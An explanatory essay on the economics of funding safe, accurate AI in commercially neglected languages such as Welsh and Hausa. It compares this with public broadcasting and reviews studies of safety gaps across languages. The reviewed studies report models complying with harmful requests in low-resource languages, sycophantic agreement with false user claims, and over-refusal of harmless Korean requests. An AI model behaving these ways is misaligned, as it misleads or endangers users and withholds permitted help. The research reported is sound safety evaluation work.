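# Who pays for safe and trustworthy AI in commercially neglected languages

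## Neglected languages, AI safety work and public broadcasting in brief

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. Most of these models can hold some sort of conversation in dozens of languages. Doing so safely and reliably is harder, because people who speak each language have to write example answers, rate the model's attempts, devise tests and deal with problems that appear later. This work costs nearly the same however many people speak the language. A company that depends on revenue from its users therefore has good reason to pay for it in English or Japanese, but little reason to do so in Welsh or Hausa.

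Economists call something a public good when one person can use it without leaving less for others, and when it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. A published set of safety examples in Hausa nearly fits that description. Governments faced a similar problem with radio and television in languages that advertisers would not support. Some of the services they paid for won their audiences' trust, while others came to present the government's view as news.

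### Neglected and low-resource

A language is commercially neglected when its speakers bring in too little revenue to cover the cost of serving them well. The speakers may be few or poor, or they may also speak a larger language that companies can use to reach them.

Few people speak Welsh, and nearly all of them also speak English. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimated that 538,000 people in Wales could speak Welsh in 2021, or 17.8% of those aged three and over, down from 562,000 ten years earlier. Someone who finds a chatbot's Welsh clumsy will usually switch to English and keep the subscription, so the company loses almost nothing by leaving its Welsh as it is.

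Hausa is a very different case. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has 80 to 100 million speakers, more than Italian, most of them in northern Nigeria and Niger. They lack money and, often, a second language to fall back on. English is Nigeria's official language, but people in rural areas and those with less schooling speak it less, according to CLEAR Global's *Language data for Nigeria*. Schooling is limited in the north. In a 2021 survey cited in LEAP Africa's *The Promise of Education* (2025), youth literacy was 32.3% in the North West and 31.1% in the North East, against 73.8% in the South East. These figures measure reading, not knowledge of English, so they are only a rough guide to how many Hausa speakers could use an English chatbot. But they suggest that many would need to talk to a model instead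 of typing, and recordings of many different Hausa speakers are among the missing resources that Adjovi and colleagues most want.

"Low-resource" refers instead to the quantity and quality of digital text, speech and test material available for building AI in a language. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), identifies two limitations of such languages: scarce data, and data that poorly represent the language and the lives of its speakers.

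The two properties often go together, but they can come apart. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a large free collection of cleaned web text with word counts for each language. Dividing those counts by the number of speakers gives a result that may surprise. (Fongbe, the other language in the survey by Adjovi and colleagues, is a national language of Benin. The Welsh figure leaves out speakers who live outside Wales.)

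| Language | Speakers | Words of web text in HPLT | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 1.5 billion | 2.86 trillion | about 1,900 |
| Welsh | 538,000 | 409 million | about 760 |
| Hausa | 80–100 million | 153 million | under 2 |
| Fongbe | about 2 million | 1.2 million | under 1 |

Welsh has well under a hundredth as many speakers as Hausa but more than twice as much text, probably in part because public bodies in Wales have to publish in Welsh. Welsh also ranks above Hausa in a second collection, *FineWeb2* (2025), where it is among the 80 largest languages, with about 520 million words, and Hausa is not. Both have very little text compared with English, and "low-resource" is a matter of degree. On a common scale from 0 (left behind) to 5 (well supplied), Adjovi and colleagues place Hausa at 3 or 4, because international media publish in it, and Fongbe at 0 or 1.

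Some languages are short of text for their size without being neglected. Hindi has about a hundred times as many speakers as Danish, but less than half as many words in the HPLT collection. Companies have a commercial reason to make up the shortage because hundreds of millions of Hindi speakers are a market, but nobody has that reason for Welsh. A one-time grant for collecting text can leave a language better resourced, but the language stays neglected if no one pays for the work that has to continue afterwards.

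### Four steps in making a model

*Learning from web text.* A model first learns to predict what comes next in a vast quantity of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. It needs plenty of text on many subjects in each language, but the web supplies this very unevenly. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English accounts for 42.1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive many developers use, but only 18.5% of the world's speakers. Chinese accounts for 5.6% of the pages and 14.3% of speakers.

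For small languages, the subject matter of the available text is as much of a problem as the amount. FineWeb2 contains 1,868 language-script pairs, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from Bible sites or Wikipedia and its sister sites. In the HPLT collection, 96% of the Fongbe documents are religious. A model can learn much of a language's grammar from scripture, but not much about vaccines or tenancy law. It may still have learned about vaccines from English text, since models transfer some knowledge between languages. This transfer is the main reason they work in small languages at all.

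A model newly trained on web text continues whatever text it receives; it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. In post-training, developers make it more helpful, accurate and safe by showing it examples of good answers and having people or other models rate its attempts. This work requires fluent speakers of each language with time to spare, who are hard to find. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) describe how their laboratory, Cohere Labs, tried to recruit them. Its Aya project attracted 3,000 collaborators from 119 countries, who wrote or checked just over 200,000 examples in 65 languages. That is an average of about 3,000 per language, but a handful of people usually wrote most of the examples in each one, so their dialect and views had to represent everyone's. The Burmese group began with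 35 keen volunteers and stopped contributing when civil war broke out.

The project used templates and machine translation to expand the dataset to 513 million pairs of prompts and responses across 114 languages. Translated examples read oddly, but Peppin and colleagues think that for rare languages the extra quantity outweighs the loss of quality. They also report that when their laboratory trained its model on a "teacher" model's safe responses to harmful requests, harmful answers to hostile prompts fell by 78 to 89%, as judged by human experts. So the poor safety of models in many languages can be improved if somebody does the work.

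*Testing.* Developers need to know how a model behaves in a language before they release it there, and the cheap method is to translate an English test. Peppin and colleagues point out that a harmful request may lose its harmful meaning, or all meaning, in translation, and the model then looks safe because it was never asked for anything dangerous. Translated knowledge tests can also miss local knowledge. Researchers at the same laboratory found that 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for models, required knowledge of a particular culture, and that 84.9% of the geography questions dealt only with North America or Europe. A high score on a Hausa translation of MMLU would therefore be little evidence that the model knows about Kano.

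Developers also cannot leave the marking of answers to another model, as they commonly do in English, because that model is likely to be less reliable in the same languages as the one being tested. Someone who speaks the language has to write the questions, or at least correct the translations, and read a good share of the answers.

*Monitoring after release.* Once people are using a model, they ask things no tester thought of. The developer needs staff who can read complaints and conversations in the language, recognise new slurs and frauds, and get the model corrected. Slang changes, and Peppin and colleagues warn that keeping safeguards up to date with it is laborious. It is often unclear whether a company accepts this duty for a given language, because developers don't consistently list the languages they support. The French company Mistral, for instance, has claimed to support only a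 handful, but people use its models in many more, and it seems unlikely that anyone is reading the complaints in those other languages.

Published text and examples can serve many models. But testing starts again with every new model and monitoring is continuous, so the one-time grants that pay for much research are a poor fit for both.

Not every organisation does all four steps. Stanford HAI distinguishes three kinds of model. Massively multilingual models cover a hundred languages or more and come mainly from large American firms. Regional models cover ten or twenty languages and come from universities, governments and nonprofits in the Global South. The third kind covers a single language. The smaller projects often save the cost of the first step by starting from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and adapt, and then spend their money on the later steps.

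### Safe and trustworthy

Here, a model is safe if it does not help with serious harm. For example, it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and does not encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Models fail at this more often in low-resource languages than in English.

Trustworthy answers must be not only safe but also accurate, suited to local conditions and independent of any government. Suppose a Welsh speaker in Wales asks what a prescription will cost, and the model replies in faultless Welsh with the charge that patients pay in England. Prescriptions are free in Wales, so the answer is useless to that person, but it would pass a safety test because it endangers nobody. A safety test would also pass an answer that repeats the defence ministry's statement as fact when a Hausa speaker asks why the army was in a certain village.

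The two overlap somewhat, because some serious harms are also local. Cohere Labs paid native speakers of eight languages to write dangerous requests for a test set and had them label each harm "global" if people anywhere would recognise it, or "local" if it depended on a particular culture or history. An insult that has preceded massacres in one region may look like an ordinary noun to a tester from another.

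Still, the distinction matters a great deal in deciding who should pay. Almost any funder wants a model that refuses to help with nerve agents, so speakers of the language need not worry much about whether a ministry, a company or a charity pays for that work. They have more reason to worry about whether a model is accurate about its funder. A government that pays for a model in its citizens' language may be content for the model to be vague or even inaccurate about that government's elections, prisons and budgets.

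### Why broadcasting is a useful comparison

Half an hour of television news in Welsh needs reporters, camera crews, editors and a studio whether forty thousand people watch it or four million, but advertisers pay by the size and wealth of the audience. Broadcasters in small languages therefore faced high fixed costs and few or poor customers, as AI developers do now, and they mostly turned to public money. The BBC has broadcast in Hausa since 1957, and S4C, the Welsh-language television channel, has been on air since 1982, which is long enough to judge the results. Over that time, governments have changed, budgets have grown and shrunk, and some services have kept their independence while others have lost it.

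Broadcasters also provide text for AI. Adjovi and colleagues list the Hausa sites of Voice of America (185,000 words), the BBC (157,000), China Radio International (104,000) and Germany's Deutsche Welle (52,000) among the main web sources of Hausa text. All four broadcasters are foreign and depend on some form of public money. In the HPLT collection, news and media sites supply 48% of the documents in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia.

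The comparison with public broadcasting has limits. Everyone receives the same broadcast, so an opposition politician can record it and complain, whereas a chatbot gives each person a different answer in private. A broadcaster also makes most of its own news, but an AI project for a small language usually builds on somebody else's model and inherits whatever that model learned in training.

Three questions make it possible to compare services as unlike as a television channel and a language model:

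1. Who pays?
2. Who appoints its leaders?
3. Who decides what it says?

A public broadcaster may get its money from a licence fee (a charge on households, set by law), a government grant, advertising or donors. The type of source matters less than how quickly a displeased funder can cut off the money. A minister may choose the director outright, or the law may place a separate organisation, called a buffer body, between the government that supplies the money and the broadcaster that spends it. A broadcaster has editorial independence when its own staff, not its funder or owner, decide what it says. Without that independence, it can become a mouthpiece that presents the government's view as fact and keeps out rival views.

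In AI, several people do the work of an editor, though few would call themselves editors. Some write the instructions that raters follow when they score answers about a disputed election. Others choose the documents that the model looks up before it replies, or list the subjects it declines to discuss. If a ministry pays for a Hausa model, these people's independence is at stake.

All three questions are necessary because the answer to one does not settle the others. Governments help pay for both the BBC's Hausa service and China Radio International's, but editors choose the stories at the BBC, while China Radio International belongs to a state media group directed by the Communist Party's propaganda department.

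## How much worse AI is in small languages

What needs funding depends on what models still get wrong in small languages, and that has changed a great deal since 2023. Most leading models have caught up on plainly harmful requests in a few languages with little data but tens of millions of speakers. Several smaller models have not, and there are hardly any results for most of the world's languages.

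### Why safety may not carry over from English

A model learns during post-training to refuse dangerous requests, mostly from English examples and ratings. Developers rely on this behavior carrying over to other languages, as some factual knowledge does, but it seems to carry over less reliably than that knowledge.

A model may understand a harmful request without connecting it to refusal. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work on how models process prompts internally. A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, and in English a harmful prompt shifts those numbers in a consistent direction compared with a harmless one. The earlier work found that this shift accompanies refusal. If the same harmful prompt in Hausa does not produce the shift, the model can understand the request and still comply.

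The way models split up text may also matter. A model reads text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list that developers draw up mainly from text in large languages. A common English word is often a single token, but a word in Khmer or Burmese may be split into several fragments. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that these fragments carry meaning poorly, so the model fails to apply what it learned in English about danger. The extra tokens also make each answer more expensive to produce.

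Another cause is a shortage of training data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists among the causes a lack of text for pre-training and of ratings by native speakers for post-training. For some local harms, such as ethnic insults, there is also no English safety training that could transfer.

### Harmful requests

The usual measure of safety is the unsafe rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts a 2023 finding that a widely used model had an unsafe rate of 79% in low-resource languages, compared with less than 1% in English. A 2024 study, which introduced a test called MultiJail, found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content when prompted in low-resource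 languages as in high-resource ones.

Those figures no longer describe the leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated MultiJail with 13 more recent models in ten languages, collecting 630 responses from each model in each language (81,900 in total). Responses were unsafe 24.5% of the time in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% of the time in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). Arabic, Korean and Thai formed a middle group.

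The table gives each model's unsafe rate in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) minus its rate in the high-resource ones, so a positive number means the model is less safe in the low-resource languages. A number such as 8B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Open-weight? | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
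| Llama 3.1-8B | yes | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | yes | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | yes | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | +2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | yes | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | yes | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | no | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | no | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | yes | −1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | yes | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | yes | −1.5 |

The top three models account for the entire average gap; across the other ten, it is about −0.2 points. All three are open-weight, but so are DeepSeek, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, which did no worse in the low-resource languages. Size alone doesn't explain the gap either, since Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and a large gap, while Gemma-2-9B is small and has almost none. Age may be part of the explanation, because Llama 3.1 and EXAONE 3.5 came out in 2024, although Lee and colleagues describe all 13 models as releases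 from 2025 and 2026.

Lee and colleagues conclude that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have gaps within 1 point, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is +2.8. They also report that the overall gap of 2.3 points could easily be chance (p = 0.24). With this many responses, a gap of that size would be far beyond chance if each response counted as a separate observation, so their test presumably used far fewer observations. Oddly, they mark Qwen 3's gap of 1.5 points as statistically significant but not Llama's gap of 17.4. The sizes of the gaps are a better guide here than the significance tests.

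The broad result is still good news, with limits. The models gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of the requests in both groups, so a small gap does not make them safe. MultiJail has also been public since 2023, and developers may have trained their models on similar requests. Its low-resource languages are also widely spoken, and Bengali alone has well over 200 million speakers.

The rest of the paper compares English with Korean, where the kind of model matters more. The team gave 14 models plainly worded harmful requests. Five leading closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while five open-weight models from international developers complied 6 points more often in Korean. Some models also refused up to about twice as many *harmless* requests in Korean as in English. An unsafe rate doesn't count these refusals, so a model can improve its score in a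 language by being less useful in it.

#### Four African languages

Oppong and colleagues report much worse results. They used Google Translate to translate a set of dangerous English questions into Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic (a language of Ethiopia) and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations. The speakers then wrote localised versions, which kept the harmful intent but phrased it as local people naturally would. The team used this collection, called LoDNA, to examine four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families.

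Their main measurement was of the models' internal numbers. They took a model's average state on harmful English prompts and subtracted its average state on harmless ones. The difference, $r_{en}$, is an arrow that points towards refusal. They calculated a second arrow, $r_{\ell}$, in the same way for each African language and asked how much of the English arrow it recovered:

$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{r_{en}\cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{en}\cdot r_{en}}\times 100\%$$

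The score is 100% if harmful prompts in a language shift a model's state exactly as English ones do, and zero if the two shifts are unrelated. For literal translations, Llama scored 27% in Swahili. None of the other eleven combinations of language and model in the main results reached 9%, and six were slightly negative. In Hausa, Qwen scored 1.0%, Mistral −0.6% and Llama −1.6%.

They also calculated how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its Hausa or Swahili equivalent. The average probability was about 1%, from which they concluded that the models failed to start refusing in over 98.8% of cases. That conclusion is too strong, because a model also counts as not refusing if it refuses in unexpected words, answers a Twi question in French, or produces nonsense. Native speakers who read the answers found plenty of nonsense, including repeated phrases,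 corrupted Amharic script, and Bible verses in the middle of Twi replies, perhaps because the models learned Twi largely from religious websites. But they also found a fluent, grammatical Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request it had clearly understood.

#### How both results can be true

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest, mainly because they tested different models. Lee and colleagues found near-zero gaps mostly in large models from leading developers, while Oppong and colleagues tested nothing above 8 billion parameters. The studies broadly agree where their models are most similar, since Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, had the largest gap in the MultiJail repeat.

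The two studies also have only Swahili in common, so the MultiJail repeat provides no direct evidence about Hausa, Twi or Amharic. Swahili was the only language in which a model in the African study kept a substantial part of the refusal signal.

Localised wording explains less than one might expect. MultiJail uses translations, and a localised request could get past a model that would refuse the translated one. But in LoDNA, the arrows for literal and localised prompts pointed almost the same way (their similarity was 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means identical). Localised Hausa prompts retained less of the English signal than literal ones in all three models in the main results, but the literal ones already retained very little.

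Finally, a model's internal signal may not predict its answers. A model could learn to refuse in Swahili by a completely different route from the one it uses in English, and it would then score badly on retained signal but well on MultiJail. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. It plausibly explains why small models fail, but it cannot show how often models give unsafe answers in Hausa.

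There is one small test of a leading company's model in Hausa. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with some two million speakers. This is weak evidence, because there were only 14 requests per language, so a single answer moves a rate by 7 points, and the English requests were blunter than the others. The software that sorted the answers also looked for English refusal phrases, so it could count a polite refusal in Hausa as compliance. Still, the drop from 90% in English to 40% in Hausa is large enough to justify a proper test in Hausa, which would not be expensive for the companies involved.

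### Agreeing with the user

Many more people will tell a chatbot something false and wait for it to agree than will ask it how to make a nerve agent. A user might say, for example, that a herbal mixture has cured their diabetes and they can stop taking insulin. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users, whether or not they are right, sycophancy.

Shah and colleagues tested six open-weight models of 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages to measure how often the models favored agreeing with a stated opinion. The researchers wrote statements of opinion on 33 topics and paired each with two replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or declined. They machine-translated the material and had two volunteers per language check it. They then calculated which of the two replies each model was more likely to produce, without having it generate any text, across 1.1 million trials.

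| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages almost absent from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The last group includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The models performed no better on dangerous subjects, such as illegal activities and drug use, than on neutral ones, such as technology and entertainment. For Qwen 2.5, the gap between the first and last groups was 19.8 points on dangerous subjects and 18.2 on neutral ones.

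A model that understood no Lao would have to choose between the two replies on superficial grounds, and might well pick the agreeing one about half the time. Four of the six figures in the last column lie between 45% and 58%, so they may reflect ignorance of the language more than a tendency to agree. But ignorance can't explain all the results, since several models chose the agreeing reply on dangerous subjects more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao. The risk to a user with diabetes is the same in either case.

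Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 are the hopeful cases. Sarvam-M's developers built it for Indian languages, which make up a good part of the low-resource group, and it was slightly less sycophantic in that group than in the high-resource languages. In the last group, its rate of sycophancy nearly tripled. Shah and colleagues credit the two models' better results to tokenizers that split Indian scripts into fewer fragments, and they call this causal evidence. But both models also had more training in the languages where they did well, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of the tokenizer. Either way, Sarvam-M's developers removed the gap in the languages they set out to serve, and the benefit did not spread to languages that had not been targeted.

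### Carrying out tasks

People increasingly use models as agents to carry out tasks such as searching a website, filling in a form or moving a meeting. Agents have to get a sequence of steps right, so small misunderstandings add up.

In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested seven agents on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. They translated the tasks and the phone's contents into ten languages and gave each agent three attempts. Every agent did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points. Claude 4.7 Opus completed 82.7% of the tasks in English and an average of 73.6% in the other languages, while Qwen 3.6-35B fell from 56.6% to 38.2%.

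Part of that gap comes from the test. The team traced Claude's failures and attributed 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to translation mistakes and 10% to the software that marked the results. In Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, which do not mark articles and plurals as English does, the agents sometimes lost track of how many things the user meant and acted on too many. Larger models did not close the gap. Among four sizes of Qwen 3.5, the smallest mixture model scored 8.1 points lower in other languages than in English, and the largest scored 12.7 points lower, because English scores improved more than the rest.

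All ten languages in that test are large, and several, such as German and Japanese, belong to rich markets. If agents perform poorly in languages with millions of paying customers, there is little reason to expect them to do better in neglected ones. In *LOWAGENT*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) tested agents in languages closer to the neglected ones. They built six working websites, including a railway booking site and a government services portal, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic, with the same tasks in each language.

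Three of the cheaper closed models completed 84 to 86% of the tasks in English. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost only 1.5 points in Hindi and 7.3 in Amharic. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 16.6 points in Amharic. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, lost 14.7 there but did worse than the older model in the other three languages. The open-weight models fell much further. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B went from 64.2% in English to 30.9% in Amharic, and Llama 3.1-8B from 40.9% to 6.4%. Every model ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and all of them might have done better at a higher one.

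The same study found a partial remedy that takes little training data. The team trained two of the open-weight models on 450 of the tasks, spread over the five languages, and tested them on the rest. Success rose by around 5 points, and by more in the four low-resource languages than in English. Some of the gain must come from familiarity with the sites, since the training and test tasks came from the same six websites, but familiarity alone ought to have helped about as much in English.

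### Health and civic answers

Few studies measure how often models make the mistakes that matter most to ordinary users. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study of GPT-OSS-20B in Hausa, in which the model recommended toxic local products as safe for people. This is a very serious error, but the study gives examples and no error rate, so a clinic in Kano can't use it to work out whether the model gets one answer in five wrong or one in five hundred.

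Researchers have studied civic questions even less. The agent test uses a government portal to measure whether a model can operate a public service's website, but the portal belongs to an invented country. News and politics are better covered. Broadcasters have tested AI answers about current events, and other researchers have found political slant that varies with the language of the question. None of this research covers everyday questions, such as which documents a voter in Niger needs, and tests translated from English are unlikely to include them.

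### What remains unpaid for

*Smaller open-weight models.* The leading companies have evidently spent something on safety in the larger low-resource languages. The gaps are widest in small open-weight models, which matter more in poor places than their modest abilities suggest. As Shah and colleagues point out, people can run them on cheap hardware where the internet connection is too poor for anything else. Local projects also start from them. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, teaching a model a new language can weaken its existing safeguards even when all the new examples are harmless. A university that adapts a Llama model to Twi may therefore make it less safe as well as more fluent, and has to pay for its own safety training and testing.

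That training need not be vast. The same review describes work on Hindi in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones, though the filtering needs people or good tools in the language. Off-the-shelf filters for catching dangerous messages before they reach a model have the same weakness, so using one may not save a project money. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, tested how well five open moderation systems could tell hateful messages from harmless ones with similar wording in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than individual native speakers. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

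*Untested languages.* The world has more than 7,000 languages, and the broadest of these 2026 studies covers 38. Adding one is slow. The Korean test by Lee and colleagues has 1,235 tasks, each with a harmful request, a harmless counterpart and a marking scheme. Straightforward translations took 10 to 25 minutes per task, and tasks whose American places and institutions had to be replaced with Korean ones took 30 to 60. That adds up to roughly 430 to 900 hours, or three to six months of full-time work for one person, not counting the time spent writing the original tasks and checking the results.

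Marking the answers also costs money, and it has to be redone for each new model, whereas most of the translation can be reused. Automatic marking is worse outside English, even in a language as well resourced as Korean. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80 for agreement with human markers on the English originals and 0.65 on the Korean translations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Local accuracy is the hardest of the three to fund for many languages at once. Requests for weapons are much the same everywhere, so a company can reuse a good deal of its English safety work once a model handles the language well. But it has no English answer to reuse for a toxic product sold only in northern Nigeria. Someone has to find out what traders in Kano's markets are selling and what is in it, write the questions, check the answers, and repeat the work when the products change.

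## Why companies underpay for small languages

A company earns back only a small part of the benefit it creates. When a language has few speakers, or its speakers are poor, that part may not cover the cost. For example, checking a model's answers about the products sold in Kano's markets could be worth far more to Hausa speakers than it costs, and still lose the company money.

### Worthwhile but unprofitable

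Under the standard test, which the economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1954, a public good should be provided as long as its total value to everyone who benefits exceeds its cost. The benefits are added together because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. *Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of lecture notes, applies the test to two people sharing a flat. They should keep paying for more space until the next square metre costs more than it is worth to the two of them together, although either one alone would stop sooner.

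Let $b_i$ be what a safe and reliable model in the language is worth to person $i$ each year, $C$ the yearly cost of making it so, and $k$ the share of the benefit that companies can collect as revenue. The public's test and the company's test are then:

$$\sum_i b_i > C \quad\text{(worth providing)} \qquad\qquad k\sum_i b_i > C \quad\text{(profitable)}$$

Because $k$ is less than 1, some languages pass the first test and fail the second.

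A hypothetical language has 600,000 speakers, and 40% of them, or 240,000 people, use chatbots. A model that works well in the language is worth $20 a year to each user, companies collect 10% of that, and making it work well costs $2 million a year. The users gain $4.8 million, but revenue is only $480,000, so no company pays. If four companies each did the work separately, they would spend $8 million to produce $4.8 million of value. The spending is worthwhile only if somebody pays once and all four can use the result.

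The 10% is probably too high. The economist Avinash Collis estimated that American users got about $97 billion of value from generative AI in 2024, on top of what they paid, while the companies' US revenue was about $7 billion, or roughly 7% of the total. The NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports an even lower share for innovators in general, William Nordhaus's estimate that they captured about 2.2% of the gains across most of the US economy after the Second World War.

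The $20 is harder to check and, like the $2 million, is a guess. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, used choice experiments to estimate how much Americans would need to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the median was $11.40. The mean was much higher, at $124.50, because a minority of users value chatbots very highly. So $20 a year is about 15% of what the median American user would need to be paid to go without chatbots for a year. That seems reasonable for the difference in value between a good model and a poor one in one's own language, but most speakers of neglected languages are much poorer than Americans.

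The table shows how many speakers the language would need under the same assumptions, and under a lower value per user that matters below.

| Number of speakers needed for | Each user gains $20 | Each user gains $5 |
|---|---|---|
| the value to exceed the cost | 250,000 | 1 million |
| four companies to break even by splitting the bill | 2.5 million | 10 million |
| one company to break even alone with a quarter of the users | 10 million | 40 million |

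If taxes pay for the work, the first row should be somewhat higher. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom, 1993) recounts Arthur Pigou's argument that taxes typically cost the economy more than the money they raise, so the benefits of a public project need to exceed its cost by a margin. The invented language easily meets this standard, with benefits 2.4 times the cost.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

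Economists often blame free riding for the shortage of data in small languages. Nicholas and Bhatia, in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, argue that every company would gain from better text on the open web, but none could keep the gain to itself. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, similarly argues in *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* that a company sharing the language data it collects also helps its competitors.

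The table suggests that free riding matters mainly for mid-sized languages. For a language with 600,000 speakers, the four companies would lose money even if they signed a binding agreement to split the cost, because each would pay $500,000 and earn $120,000. For a language with five million speakers, the four together would earn twice what the work costs, but a company that paid alone for work its rivals could copy would lose half of what it spent, so each would prefer to wait for another to pay. Purchase commitments and levies are two ways to solve this problem, but for the smallest languages a levy would have to be a real transfer of money, because the companies would lose money even if they cooperated.

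Secrecy is another way to avoid free riding. A company that keeps its examples to itself makes a profit if it wins all five million speakers as customers. But its rivals' customers get no benefit from the examples unless the rivals pay to repeat the work.

Not every company behaves as this arithmetic implies. Cohere published the Aya examples and models for anyone to use, including its competitors. It probably gained in reputation and recruitment, and its 3,000 collaborators supplied much of the labour. A company may also accept free riders if it has enough to gain on its own. Varian's short theoretical paper *System Reliability and Free Riding* models two parties contributing to a shared system in which only their total effort counts. The party with more to gain relative to its costs does all the work. One large company could therefore plausibly end up supplying Swahili data to the whole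 industry, but no company has enough to gain from Fongbe to do the same.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) argues that developers who spend more time collecting safety data are plausibly less competitive, but that this depends on how customers respond to safety. A customer who cannot tell that a confident answer in Hausa is wrong will not switch to a company whose model answers correctly.

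### Speakers who can switch to English

The $20 estimate applies only if people have no good alternative. Nearly all Welsh speakers can use a model in English, so a good Welsh model is worth to them only what it adds over a good English one. If that is $5 a year, the total value falls to $1.2 million, less than the $2 million cost. On the efficiency test, both companies and governments would then be right not to invest in a Welsh model.

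One reply is that few bilingual people keep their languages apart. The Center for Global Development gives the example of a Rwandan mother who is most comfortable in Kinyarwanda but uses French words when she discusses health. Neither an excellent French model nor one trained on pure Kinyarwanda would serve her well. This is a good reason not to assume that everyone who knows some French or English is well served by models in those languages. The argument is much weaker for Welsh, because most Welsh speakers can hold the entire conversation in English.

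Another reply is that people who never use the model may also benefit from it. Samuelson's sum covers everyone who benefits, and someone in Cardiff who speaks no Welsh may still want the language to survive. Divided among the people of Wales, about three million, the missing $800,000 comes to 27 cents each a year. It is plausible that people value the model that much, but the evidence is weak because they could say the same of almost anything. It is also hard to know how much one more Welsh-speaking chatbot helps the language survive.

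An argument from rights doesn't depend on weighing costs against benefits. If citizens are entitled to deal with the state in Welsh, and the health service starts answering patients through a chatbot, it owes them a Welsh version as safe as the English one, whatever bilingual patients would pay for it. Efficiency matters only in choosing the cheapest way to provide it. This seems the soundest case for Welsh, but it places the duty only on the state, and only for the state's own services, so it gives an American company no reason to pay.

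Hausa is different because so many of its speakers speak no other language. It has far more speakers than the minimum in the table, but they are poor. Suppose that 8 million of them use a model, and that each would pay at most $2 a year for it to work well. The total is $16 million, eight times the $2 million cost, but the companies would collect only $1.6 million and lose money. Even the $16 million understates the benefit, because a farmer with very little cash can offer only a few cents for advice that might save a child's life. A donor who wants to do the most good per dollar should therefore pay for Hausa before Welsh.

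### What happened in radio

Economists worked out much of this theory for broadcasting. Steiner (1952) showed why stations would copy one another's popular programmes, and Spence and Owen (1977) analysed why specialist programmes would often not be made, in *Television Programming, Monopolistic Competition, and Welfare*. Anderson and Coate (1999), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, illustrate both results with a town where three quarters of radio listeners like country music and one quarter like talk. The town may end up with two country stations, because a second one would get half the country audience, or three eighths of all listeners, while a talk station would get only a quarter. Even when there is room for a talk station, it may not appear, because advertisers will not pay enough to reach a quarter of the listeners, although those listeners would gain more than the station costs.

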